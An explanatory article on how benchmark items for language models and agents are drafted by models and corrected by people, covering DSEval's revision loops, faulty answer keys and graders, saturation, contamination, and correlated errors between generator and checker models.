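# Benchmarks written by language models and corrected by people

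## What is a benchmark item, and why let a language model write it?

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a set of problems that researchers give to different models to compare them. Most benchmarks today test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text and computer code by training on huge amounts of text. Many benchmarks test agents, which are language models that can use tools to run programs, edit files or search the web over many steps. The score is usually the percentage of problems a model gets right. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to choose between training methods.

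Until a few years ago people wrote most of these problems or took them from existing exams. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) had a language model classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark. The share using test material generated by a language model rose from 15.6% in 2022 to 49.5% in 2024 and has stayed near half since. Wang did not measure how accurate the classifications were, so small changes in the share mean little, but labelling errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a threefold rise. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which people reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, also found model-generated data to be common. It appeared in 31.2% of the papers, while 43.3% had newly handcrafted problems.

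### The parts of an item

An item is one problem in a benchmark, together with whatever is needed to mark a response. *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The data is a table of countries with columns for population in 2023, population in 2050 and land area. The question is what the correlation is between population density in those two years, rounded to two decimals. The answer key is a line of Python code that divides each population column by the land area, correlates the two results and rounds. The grader is the program that decides whether a response passes. Here it compares the agent's result with the result of the answer key's code, at a tolerance of zero. It also enforces a time limit and checks for side effects, such as changes to data that the agent should have left alone.

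Each part can be wrong while the others are fine. The question doesn't specify which kind of correlation to compute, and the reference code uses the most common, Pearson's. An agent that correlated the countries' ranks instead could get a different number and fail. This is a small flaw because few analysts would read the question that way, but the same kind of ambiguity can be more serious. On another problem about the same kind of table, an agent called CoML ignored the column of 2050 figures and made its own forecast. Zhang and colleagues count that as the agent's error, which is fair as long as the question and the table make clear which figures to use. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly blames the agent if it misses a clearly stated requirement, and the item if the agent would have to guess what the tests check.

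Unstated requirements are common. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that build benchmarks of software changes. Three engineers reviewed 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged five plainly wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for leaving out details, such as the priorities of certain items, that were in the developers' solution but not in the task.

Now suppose the question is clear but whoever wrote the reference code forgot to divide by land area. The grader works as intended, but it compares answers with the wrong correlation. Agents that work out the densities correctly fail, unless the two correlations agree to two decimals, and an agent that also forgets to divide by land area passes. This kind of fault is hard to notice because the code still runs and yields a plausible number between −1 and 1.

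A grader can be too lax or too strict. If the one above checked only that the code ran and returned a number, any number would pass. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a grader that was too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the grading, clarified some vague task descriptions, and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools. It is unclear how much of the rise came from fixing the grader alone.

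Sometimes two parts of an item don't match. Anthropic also describes tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, in which the question set a target score for the agent to reach, but the grader required a score above that target. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

An item with any of these defects is faulty, and an audit is a check of finished items to find or count the faulty ones. One benchmark can have several kinds of defect. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. Those that the benchmark's makers confirmed included descriptions that made a task impossible, mismatched measures of success, and graders that rejected correct solutions.

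### Why old items wear out

A benchmark is useful for ranking only while it separates the best models from each other. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading scores are near the highest yet seen and so close together that chance could explain the differences. They measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error is roughly how much the gap would vary if the benchmark had drawn different items of the same kind. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on a test of 400 items, the index is about 0.86, which counts as high. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

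That count of 29 is less robust than the ranking of the benchmarks, because it depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the error as if a test had only the square root of its real number of items, so a test with 400 items is treated as having 20. With all 400, the index in the example drops to about 0.05. In their sensitivity check, using the full number of items barely changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band.

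Scores on *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* show more clearly how fast models improve. This benchmark, run by the research group Epoch AI, has 43 problems written by expert mathematicians. It is the hardest part of a larger collection whose toughest problems take a specialist several days. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 and that its successor, Claude Fable 5, has since reached 88%. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and dropped 7 in June 2026, so the two scores may not be based on the same problems. But even if all 12 corrections had gone in its favour, Claude Opus 4.5 would have stayed below 40%.

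Benchmark problems and answers published on the web can also end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. This is usually called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence of it. The researchers tested base models, which have been trained on bulk text but not tuned to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it continue writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next four problems of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, in their original order and with their reference solutions. It even reproduced a spelling mistake, and none of this text was in its input. Across all runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers.

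When the researchers gave no credit for recited items, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of four models to last. The lower score may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. Leakage also affects some models less than others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points under the same rule. Keeping items secret should at least hinder recitation, but it may do less against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though I would not rely on that result because their sample included only four private ones. A benchmark that top models have nearly solved needs new items, whether or not it is secret.

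Writing new items by hand can take a lot of expert labour. For *FrontierScience* (2026), 42 former olympiad medallists and national coaches helped to create one set of questions, and 45 scientists wrote another, in which each problem should take a researcher at least three to five hours to solve. Few records show how long the writing itself takes. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research and document-making, gives a partial figure. Its edit logs suggest that a person needs about three hours to produce the finished document for one task, which serves as the reference answer. That figure doesn't include the time needed to build a grader.

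Checking can be much quicker than writing. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), experts in machine learning and finance took about 24 minutes per machine-written problem to solve it themselves, compare their answer with the key and read through the reasoning. The two kinds of task are too different to give a ratio. Still, if a model can do the slow part, experts can get through more items in the same time.

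### Who writes and who checks

Practice runs from no automation to nearly complete automation, in three broad steps.

At the first step, people write everything. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 256 professionals with an average of 12.9 years' experience in fields such as banking, consulting and law wrote and reviewed the tasks. For a fifth of the tasks, experts who had neither written nor reviewed them did the work from scratch to confirm that it was possible. People may still use models to filter the items. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote their own simple starting questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. Items written by people can still contain errors. The FrontierMath update of June 2026, for example, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

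At the second step, a language model, called the generator, drafts the items and people correct them. DSEval, the family of benchmarks behind the population-density example, was built this way, with GPT-4 as the generator. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, shows how much work correction can take, whether a model or a person writes the first drafts. For that benchmark, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 marking criteria, and proposed 3,842 changes to the criteria. Some tasks and criteria were then changed again without another round of human review. A statement that experts reviewed a benchmark may therefore refer to an earlier version of its items.

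At the third step, a model drafts the items and only programs or other models check them. *BenchBench* (Zheng and Liu, 2026) had several language models design test items from summaries of existing benchmarks, in subjects from medicine to mathematics. A panel of models then answered the items. Programs marked the responses where an exact or numerical comparison was possible, and a judging model marked the rest. The filters kept about 15,000 of the 16,700 items, but these counts don't show how many of the kept items were faulty.

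Nobody seems to know how many benchmarks with model-written material had a human reviewer. Wang labeled where the material came from, but those labels do not measure the human work in design or review.

Developers also use language models to write training data, but a fault rate that is tolerable there can be far too high for a benchmark. A model trained on a million examples will usually learn the correct pattern despite one wrong label, because the correct examples outweigh it, though the model can learn errors that all lean the same way. In a benchmark, a wrong key marks down every model that answers correctly, each time anyone runs the test. On a set as small as FrontierMath's Tier 4, a single wrong key moves a score by more than two points.

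Sound items are also not enough. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people make with it. They give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even if every key is right and every question is clear, a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles large numbers. Somebody has to notice that, just as somebody has to notice the missing land area or the unstated requirement. A generator can take over much of the typing and some of the thinking. Which human work can benchmark makers give up before the scores no longer support the claims people make with them?

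## How does a seed idea become a finished problem set?

DSEval, the family of data science benchmarks behind the population-density example, is a good case to follow because Zhang and colleagues describe what the model and people did at each step and print the instructions they gave the model. Each problem set is a group of related items, and later items may depend on earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues organised the work as two loops. In the inner loop, a model drafts one problem set and a person revises it, sometimes handing it back to the model for more work, until it is acceptable. In the outer loop, the accepted sets and the reviewers' comments go into the prompt for the next drafts.

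DSEval used the whole process for only one of its four benchmarks, DSEval-Kaggle, which has 396 items in 31 problem sets. It built the other three by converting 429 existing exercises and programming questions, so the generator had to produce much less new material.

### From dataset to draft

Each of the 31 sets began with a seed idea, a small input that gives the generator something specific to write about. The seed was a dataset from Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete to analyse it. Zhang and colleagues chose datasets smaller than 10 megabytes that were published after April 2023 and had more than 100 user votes by September 2023. They paired each dataset with its most popular notebook, a document in which a Kaggle user had analysed the data with code and comments. Selecting by votes favoured data that people found worth analysing, and choosing recent datasets made it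 less likely that the models under test had seen them in training.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, wrote each problem set in two steps. It first wrote a sketch listing the skills to test, the approximate number of items, the topic of each and how they were related. Under its instructions, it could take ideas from the notebook but not copy it. The instructions specified 10 to 15 items, and the finished sets average just under 13. A person revised the sketch, GPT-4 expanded it into a full problem set with questions, reference code and grader settings, and a person revised that too.

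In the first revision, at the sketch stage, reviewers had to understand the dataset, adjust how the items depended on each other and occasionally look something up on the web. In the second, at the full-draft stage, they mostly corrected reference code and grader settings. This split makes sense because the plan is easy to change while it is still a list. In the two DSEval benchmarks with linked items, an item builds on about two earlier ones on average, and the longest chain has ten links. Moving an early item after GPT-4 had written all the code could have meant rewriting most of the set.

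Reviewers could also fix part of a set, ask GPT-4 to refine or extend the rest, and then check the set again. Zhang and colleagues had people revise every item at least once before it entered the benchmark.

### One file for people, models and machines

To make this exchange practical, Zhang and colleagues designed a format called the DSEval Annotation Language. A problem set in this format is a single Python file, with a marker line between items. Each item has a block of text with the question and the grader settings, followed by the reference code that serves as the answer key.

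Besides the tolerance and the time limit, the settings of the population-density item give the address of the data file and name a variable that the agent's code may not use, a table held back for testing. Most items need far fewer settings, because five of the roughly 6.5 checks the grader runs on an average item are the same for all 825 items in the four benchmarks. These five include checks on whether the code crashes and whether it changes data it should have left alone, and two that only combine the results of other checks. The writer only has to specify what is special about the item. For 276 items, the grader inspects particular variables after the agent's code has run, and for 136 it runs a function the agent has written on a series of test cases.

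People, models and the grading program all use this same file. A reviewer can open it in a code editor and run the items one by one, which exposes any key that crashes but not a key like the one with the forgotten land area. A language model was trained on a lot of Python and can learn the few extra conventions from examples. The grading program reads both the question and the key from this file, so nobody has to copy revisions into separate systems and risk leaving an old version in one of them. An accepted set can also go straight into the next prompt as an example, which the outer loop depends on.

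The benchmark also uses reference code to reset the agent's working session before each item in a problem set, restoring the state that the code would have left behind. An agent that fails the third item can therefore still start the fourth with the right data. But a mistake in the reference code for the third item gives every agent the wrong data for the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the test without the reset, so an agent's mistakes carried over to later items. On DSEval-Kaggle, an agent using GPT-4 fell from 64.9% to 59.3%, and one using CodeLlama-34B, a weaker model, fell from 27.8% to 17.9%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the drops show that a score on linked items depends partly on whether the benchmark lets mistakes carry over.

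### One question, one answer

The instructions for GPT-4, which Zhang and colleagues call the guide, cover everything from file names to the naming of new columns. The most important rule is that the reference result must be "the one and only possible answer to the question", because the grader looks for a match with it. The guide gives the example of asking for the mean and standard deviation of one column, returned as a pair, instead of a summary of the dataset, which could have many good answers.

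New columns should follow the naming style of the existing ones, if there is one, so that an agent is more likely to produce the expected name. Each item should ideally result in a single value, such as a number, a piece of text or a table. GPT-4 could also rewrite any part of the sketch that was ambiguous or made no sense.

The rule about single answers also limits what the benchmark can measure. The guide excludes charts, system design, model training and open questions, because the team had no automatic way to mark them. A high score on DSEval-Kaggle is therefore no evidence of skill at deciding which question to ask or how to present the result, which is a good part of a data scientist's job. Some items do involve model training, since 26 across the four benchmarks use a check for trained models. The team may have added the exclusion after some of those items were written, since the printed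 guide is the final version, or reviewers may have added the items by hand.

Another instruction is to write a set more difficult than all the examples in the prompt. As accepted sets become examples, later sets should be harder than earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by counting function calls, expressions, conditions and loops in the reference code, and DSEval-Kaggle has the widest spread of difficulty among their four benchmarks. This is consistent with a gradual rise, but the variety of the datasets could explain it just as well.

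A written rule can't guarantee that a question has only one answer. Whoever writes a question usually has one reading in mind and finds it hard to notice the others.

### One item from seed to final version

One of the seeds was a table of patient profiles. A copy on another data-sharing site, Baselight's *Disease Symptom And Patient Profile Dataset*, has 349 rows and 10 columns. The columns record a disease, four symptoms such as fever and cough, the patient's age, gender, blood pressure and cholesterol level, and a positive or negative outcome.

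The finished problem set starts with an easy item, in which the agent must load the file into a variable called `disease`. In the second, the agent must give the number of positive and negative outcomes, using labels specified in the item to satisfy the single-answer rule. In the third, the agent must correct the imbalance between the two outcomes. Zhang and colleagues published only the final versions, so the sketch and first draft described next illustrate how the third item could have developed.

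Suppose the sketch was only "deal with the imbalance between positive and negative outcomes", and GPT-4 turned this into the question "Balance the dataset", with code that repeats random rows from the smaller group. A reviewer would have three objections. An agent could balance the groups just as well by removing rows from the larger one. Even if it repeated rows, picking them at random would give a different table on each run. The question also doesn't specify where to put the result, so the grader would have no fixed place to check.

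The final question deals with all of this. The agent must duplicate random rows from the smaller group until both groups are the same size, using the `resample` function from the scikit-learn library. The random seed is fixed at 123 so that the draw is repeatable. The agent must save the result as `disease_balanced`, which the grader compares with the reference table, ignoring row order.

This is much better than the illustrative draft, but it arguably still has two answers. In a table with five positive rows and three negative rows (A, B and C), an agent could keep all three negative rows and add two random copies, perhaps of A and C. That is the most literal way to "randomly duplicate some rows from the minority class". The reference code instead draws five new rows from A, B and C, with repeats allowed, and discards the originals. It might draw A, A, B, B and B, which leaves out C. When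 the two groups are of similar size, a draw like this loses roughly a third of the original minority rows. Both solutions use the named function and the fixed seed, but they produce different tables, so an agent that chose the literal one would fail.

The order of the items is also a problem. The fifth item asks the agent to split the balanced table into a training set and a test set, with 20% of the rows for testing. Because the rows were duplicated before the split, copies of the same patient can land in both sets. The model would then be tested on rows it had already seen in training, and its score would be too high. The usual practice is to split first and duplicate rows only in the training set. An agent that would otherwise do this still has to duplicate first to pass.

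Changing the order of the items in a sketch would only mean moving one line. The problem with the order is harder to notice in the full draft, because the code runs and the instructions for the split are clear when read alone. This set had gone through human revision and was chosen to show what the benchmark looks like. One example can't show how common such faults are, but it shows that some can remain after two rounds of revision.

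### The outer loop as it ran

GPT-4 first drafted all 31 sets without an example to imitate. Reviewers picked one, revised it and left the other 30 for further generation. They then worked through the rest in increasingly large groups. The paper's appendix gives the numbers but labels two successive stages "third". The later one must be the fourth, since the last stage is the fifth. The size of the final group can be found by subtraction.

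| Stage | Accepted sets available as examples | Sets revised | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 (also labelled "third") | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 22 | 31 |

It makes sense to start slowly, because the first drafts come from the weakest version of the guide, and a reviewer who corrected all 31 sets at once would repeat many of the same comments. When a comment goes into the guide after the first set, the other 30 can benefit. Some rules in the final guide seem to have begun this way. One warns against sorting data that lies between 0 and 1 into bands of 0–10 and 10–20, which is so specific that a draft had probably made this mistake.

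Of the 31 sets, 22 reached their final revision only in the last stage, when the prompt could draw on nine accepted sets. When there were more than five examples to choose from, the team selected them at random, which by the table's count happened only in the last stage. Random selection and an instruction not to make a new set a mixture of existing ones probably helped keep the drafts from all resembling the same few examples.

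Zhang and colleagues found that repeating the outer loop reduced the number of repetitive questions and of drafts that ignored the data, but a person still had to fix ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys one at a time. This is plausible because a few good examples can help a model choose a range of topics and judge how closely to look at a table, but can't establish whether a particular line of code gives the right answer for a new table. The finding comes from the team's experience, not a controlled comparison, so it is hard to separate the effect of the examples from that of the improved guide.

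Using accepted sets as examples can also spread mistakes. If the patient set was accepted early, later drafts had an example to follow in which duplication comes before the split. Accepted sets therefore deserve more scrutiny if they will serve as examples, especially the first one.

### Several reviews or one at the end?

In a simpler design, the model would write everything and an expert would accept or reject the finished items. This is easy to organise, and the expert reviews each item without having worked on it. But by then, any flaw in the plan has been built into the code of several items, and the expert's comments on one item don't improve the next.

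People who write school and university tests face the same choice. *STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a review system for model-written test questions on critical thinking, and contrasts it with the usual practice of using experts only for a final check. In this system, experts judge the passage, the question and the answer choices separately. Their ratings, comments and edits are meant to improve the prompt, as in the outer loop, and later to train the model that writes the questions.

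A program first calculates some simple measures to help the reviewer. One is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, an estimate of the school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A readability formula puts a passage with 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word at about grade 8, which suits a test for grades 7 and 8. The formula measures only the length of sentences and words, so it can flag a passage that is too hard to read but can't detect factual errors. An expert then rates each part as usable, in need of revision or unusable, and can edit the wording directly.

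Kim and colleagues also had the generator draft ten choices for each multiple-choice question, although their questions normally have four. The reviewer could then pick the best four, which is usually less work than rewriting a bad one.

The process has completed only its first round so far, with one expert and 24 items, so the results do not show whether the feedback improves later drafts. They do show the benefit of rating the parts of each item separately. Among six fill-in-the-blank items, the expert rated the passage unacceptable in four, but gave none of the six the lowest rating for overall quality. Someone who saw only the overall ratings would have known that five of the items needed some revision, but not that most of the passages had to be discarded. The results also do not show how far another expert would have agreed.

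Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, rated the same items with the same criteria, and none gave any of those six passages the lowest rating. On the multiple-choice items, o3-mini gave the top rating to all 180 answer choices, while the expert gave it to 130. This leniency explains why Kim and colleagues wanted a person at each step, but it is a poor guide to how current models would rate the items, because these models are from 2024 and early 2025.

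A late check can still be very effective if the reviewer can compare the item with something independent. Zhang and colleagues could do this for the 40 items they took from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The site publishes its questions but not its solutions or tests, so GPT-4 wrote both. The team then submitted 38 of the solutions to LeetCode's grader, which accepted 27. They corrected ten of the other eleven and found that the last had failed because of an invalid test on the site. Finally, they let an agent attempt the items and compared their grader's results with LeetCode's. When their grader had passed a response that LeetCode's rejected, they made their tests stricter.

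That procedure caught wrong answer keys and lax graders without relying on a reader to notice them. The Kaggle sets had no similar check. People also get used to an item after revising it several times, and DSEval's reviewers both revised the sets and decided when they were finished. Early and late review have different strengths, and a benchmark can use both.

### The same loops in 2026

More recent projects have added a separate final approval. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used both loops to produce more than 1,000 tasks on teaching English as a second language. Specialists wrote the first examples by hand, whereas DSEval had started with none. Models then drafted tasks, marking criteria and reference answers in batches of at most 144, with 12 for each of 12 teaching skills. Experts revised the drafts, and their changes could lead to a new round of generation. Approved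 items and improved prompts were used to generate the next batch. Before publication, an expert other than the reviser had to approve each item.

Lesson plans and advice to learners have no single right answer, so DSEval's central rule does not work here. Edgell and colleagues replace it with a list of criteria that a response either meets or does not. Each has a weight between −10 and +10, and the score is the sum of the weights for the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. One task comes from a learner who reads and writes English well but panics when speaking. A response can earn 8 points for explaining why this happens, 7 for suggesting strategies, 16 for three criteria about emotional support, and 9 for using language at the right level, for a total of 40. If it misses only a support criterion worth 4 points, it scores 36 out of 40, or 90%. If it is also culturally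 inappropriate, it loses 10 points and drops to 65%.

Many of these criteria apply to every task of a certain kind. The team settled these shared criteria before generating the ones for individual tasks, because people's standards tend to shift as they read more answers. Sharing criteria keeps the marking consistent, but one poor criterion can affect many tasks. For example, the shared list for conversation practice awards 8 points for replying without too much delay, which a judging model cannot assess from the text of a reply. In a later study, 221 practitioners rated the tasks an average of 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity and the criteria 4.18 for adequacy. These are good ratings, but a few of the criteria could still be bad.

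*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles, with people writing all the tasks and an AI agent reviewing them first. The benchmark has 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels. The agent checks the instructions, files and marking criteria of all five levels, points to any part that breaks a design rule, explains why and suggests a repair. The writer revises and resubmits until the agent approves the task. Two people then review it independently, and it enters the benchmark only if both accept it.

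This process also has an outer loop, but it improves the reviewer instead of the writer. The team keeps its review rules in written instructions for the agent and can update them when the same fault appears in several drafts. One design rule, which resembles DSEval's, is that each marking criterion must have a single, unambiguous expected outcome.

The benchmark needs such a rule because an agent must meet every criterion in a level to reach the next one. A first level has about 19 criteria on average. If one criterion in a hundred wrongly rejected good work, a first level of that size would have about a one-in-six chance of containing at least one such criterion. An agent that failed because of it would also lose the chance to attempt the four later levels. DSEval's reset avoids this kind of loss.

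The order of review also matters. If the agent flags something that is fine, the author loses some time and may make a needless change. If it misses a real fault, the task goes to two people who know it has already passed one review.

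## What goes wrong when the model works alone?

In early experiments for DSEval, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4 write problem sets without human revision and found four kinds of fault. The drafts were repetitive, with especially frequent questions about hypothesis tests. They drifted from the actual dataset, for example by skipping necessary data cleaning. Some questions were too vague to answer, and some answer keys or grader settings were wrong.

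The outer loop reduced repetition and neglect of the data, but it did not reduce the need for a person to correct vague questions and wrong answer keys. If hypothesis tests appear in every draft, one extra line in the prompt can reduce them in all later drafts. But an error such as a forgotten division by land area affects one item, and someone has to find it before anyone can write a warning against it.

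A general rule can reduce some ambiguity. When GPT-4 converted LeetCode's programming questions into DSEval's format, the results were often ambiguous without sample inputs and outputs, so the team told it to include samples in every item. The answer keys were harder to fix. Ten of the 38 solutions that the team checked on LeetCode (26%) were wrong, even though people had written the original questions.

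GPT-4 wrote 74% of the answer keys correctly, and when it later took the finished test as an agent, it solved 75% of the 40 items. The samples were small and the set-ups differed, but the match is plausible, because a model that writes a key by solving the problem will be wrong about as often as when it takes the test. This is a serious limit if the benchmark is meant to be hard for such models.

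### What better prompting can fix

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these faults without human revision. Their system, BenchMaker, which first appeared in February 2025, needs only a short description of the skill to test. Its default generator was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They compared BenchMaker with plain prompting and with three human-written benchmarks: MATH for mathematics, MMLU-Pro for academic subjects and HellaSwag for common sense.

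They judge a benchmark on ten criteria in four groups: validity, diversity, difficulty, and the quality of the benchmark as a whole. These are the results for mathematics:

| Criterion | Measure | MATH (human) | Plain prompting | BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Validity:* correct keys | Judging model's score, with MATH set to 1 | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.922 |
| Relevance to the task | Judging model's score, with MATH set to 1 | 1.000 | 1.120 | 1.151 |
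| *Diversity:* wording | Entropy of word frequencies | 8.032 | 7.105 | 8.930 |
| Meaning | Average distance between items in a numerical map of meaning | 0.668 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Behaviour | How much the pattern of models passing and failing varies between items | 0.363 | 0.366 | 0.407 |
| *Difficulty:* control | Rank correlation of labelled and actual difficulty | 0.178 | 0.115 | 0.450 |
| Upper limit | Models' error rate on the hardest items | 0.652 | 0.570 | 0.650 |
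| *Whole benchmark:* effectiveness | Correlation with 21 models' scores on MATH | – | 0.654 | 0.931 |
| Robustness | Correlation of scores after rewording the request | – | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| Efficiency | Cost and time per item | high | $0.002, 0.17 min | $0.005, 0.42 min |

Plain prompting produced cheap, relevant items, but many had wrong answer keys, the wording was monotonous and the difficulty labels were nearly useless. Yuan and colleagues then added remedies one at a time and measured each one's effect on the mathematics items.

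To vary the items, BenchMaker assigns each one random attributes from a list the generator wrote. The generator writes five candidates, and the system keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the examples in the prompt. This raised the wording score from 7.1 to 8.6. The behaviour score stayed the same, so the more varied wording didn't make the items test models in more varied ways. The score for correct answer keys fell to 0.660.

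Two remedies for wrong answer keys had a large effect. In the first, the generator checks its work after writing each part of an item (the question, the worked solution and the answer) and starts again if it finds an error, which raised the score to 0.928. In the second, added to the first, it answers its own question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two worked solutions and chooses one, which raised the score to 0.987. Only asking the generator to review each finished item had helped a little in mathematics and hardly at all in language understanding.

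For difficulty, the generator's own ratings were poor, so BenchMaker uses its failures instead:

difficulty = attempts that disagree with the key ÷ all attempts

This roughly doubled the correlation with actual difficulty, from 0.202 to 0.424. BenchMaker then prompts the generator with its hardest items so far to produce a harder one, using suggested strategies such as requiring more reasoning steps.

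The full system came much closer to the human benchmarks on all three tasks. The correlation of scores rose from 0.867 to 0.969 in language understanding and from 0.844 to 0.946 in common sense. A larger generator added little. GPT-4o raised the score for correct keys in mathematics from 0.922 to 0.931, at about 16 times the cost.

These correlations provide little evidence about the best models. The 21 models ranged from small ones such as Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3, and a benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones but still fail to rank the top few.

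The scores for answer-key correctness depend on a debatable correction. On MATH, where Yuan and colleagues assumed that every key is right, the judging model o3-mini gave lower scores when it wrote a longer analysis, so they adjusted all scores for length. But a judge may also write more because it has found a real error, and the adjustment then hides part of the problem. In language understanding, BenchMaker's adjusted score was 1.032, nominally better than the human-written benchmark's.

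The team also read 80 random items and found six faulty ones (7.5%), three with wrong answer keys and three with confusing questions. With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The judging model flagged five of the 80, including only three of the six that the team found.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

One reason for such misses is that models tend to make the same mistakes. An example is the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but eight are multiples of both, so the answer is 33. A generator that doesn't subtract the overlap writes 41 in the key, along with a worked solution that also arrives at 41.

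If the checking model also forgets the overlap, it gets 41 and approves the item. If it makes some other mistake, it gets a different number, and the disagreement exposes the faulty key. A checker that makes mistakes can therefore still be useful, as long as they differ from the mistake in the key. A neat worked solution is weak evidence that the key is right, since it comes from the same misunderstanding.

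In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but a checker faces those tempting options too.

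Models from the same company shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies, so a strong checker from another developer is less independent than it seems. Faulty questions may explain part of this trend, because when the official key is wrong, two accurate models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

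Kim, Garg and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the model that supplied the key scored too high because they got credit for sharing its mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because they lost credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

This undermines a reassuring argument about wrong keys by Yuan and colleagues. They suppose that a share K of the keys is wrong, and that two models, A and B, each match a wrong key with the same probability p. If θ is a model's accuracy on the sound items, then:

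score of A = (1 − K)θ<sub>A</sub> + Kp

score of B = (1 − K)θ<sub>B</sub> + Kp

The term Kp cancels in the difference, leaving (1 − K)(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>), so wrong keys shrink the gap between the models but can't reverse it.

When errors are correlated, however, p, the share of wrong keys a model matches, is not the same for both models. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and A solves 80% of the sound items while B solves 78%. If A matches 10% of the wrong keys and B, a close relative of the generator, matches 60%, then A scores 76.5% and B scores 77.1%, so B ranks above A even though A solves more of the sound items.

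### Tests that miss unfamiliar bugs

In programming, the grader is usually a set of tests, and a model that writes them can leave out the same cases it overlooks when writing code. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* using TCGBench, a collection of 1,840 contest problems with an average of 37 wrong solutions per problem, all submitted by people.

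In one study, three open models, including DeepSeek-V3, wrote 50 tests for each programming problem. Many of the tests were invalid. The valid ones often caught less than 60% of the wrong solutions, and they caught every known wrong solution for fewer than one problem in ten. Solutions written by models passed these tests easily but did much worse on the official tests of AtCoder, a contest site. The models' errors also closely resembled each other, far more than people's errors did.

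These tests miss bugs in model-written code as well as in human code, so the gaps matter even when only models are being tested. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that uses a model to help generate its tests, and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

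Adding more tests of the same kind soon stops helping. If each test has a probability p of catching a given bug, and ρ is the average correlation between tests, the chance that n tests catch the bug is roughly:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)</sup>

Suppose the chance p that one test catches the bug is 0.2. Fifty independent tests would almost certainly catch it. If the tests have a correlation of only 0.1, fifty of them catch it about 85% of the time, and adding more can't raise that above 89%. The formula is an approximation, but detection rates also levelled off in the experiments.

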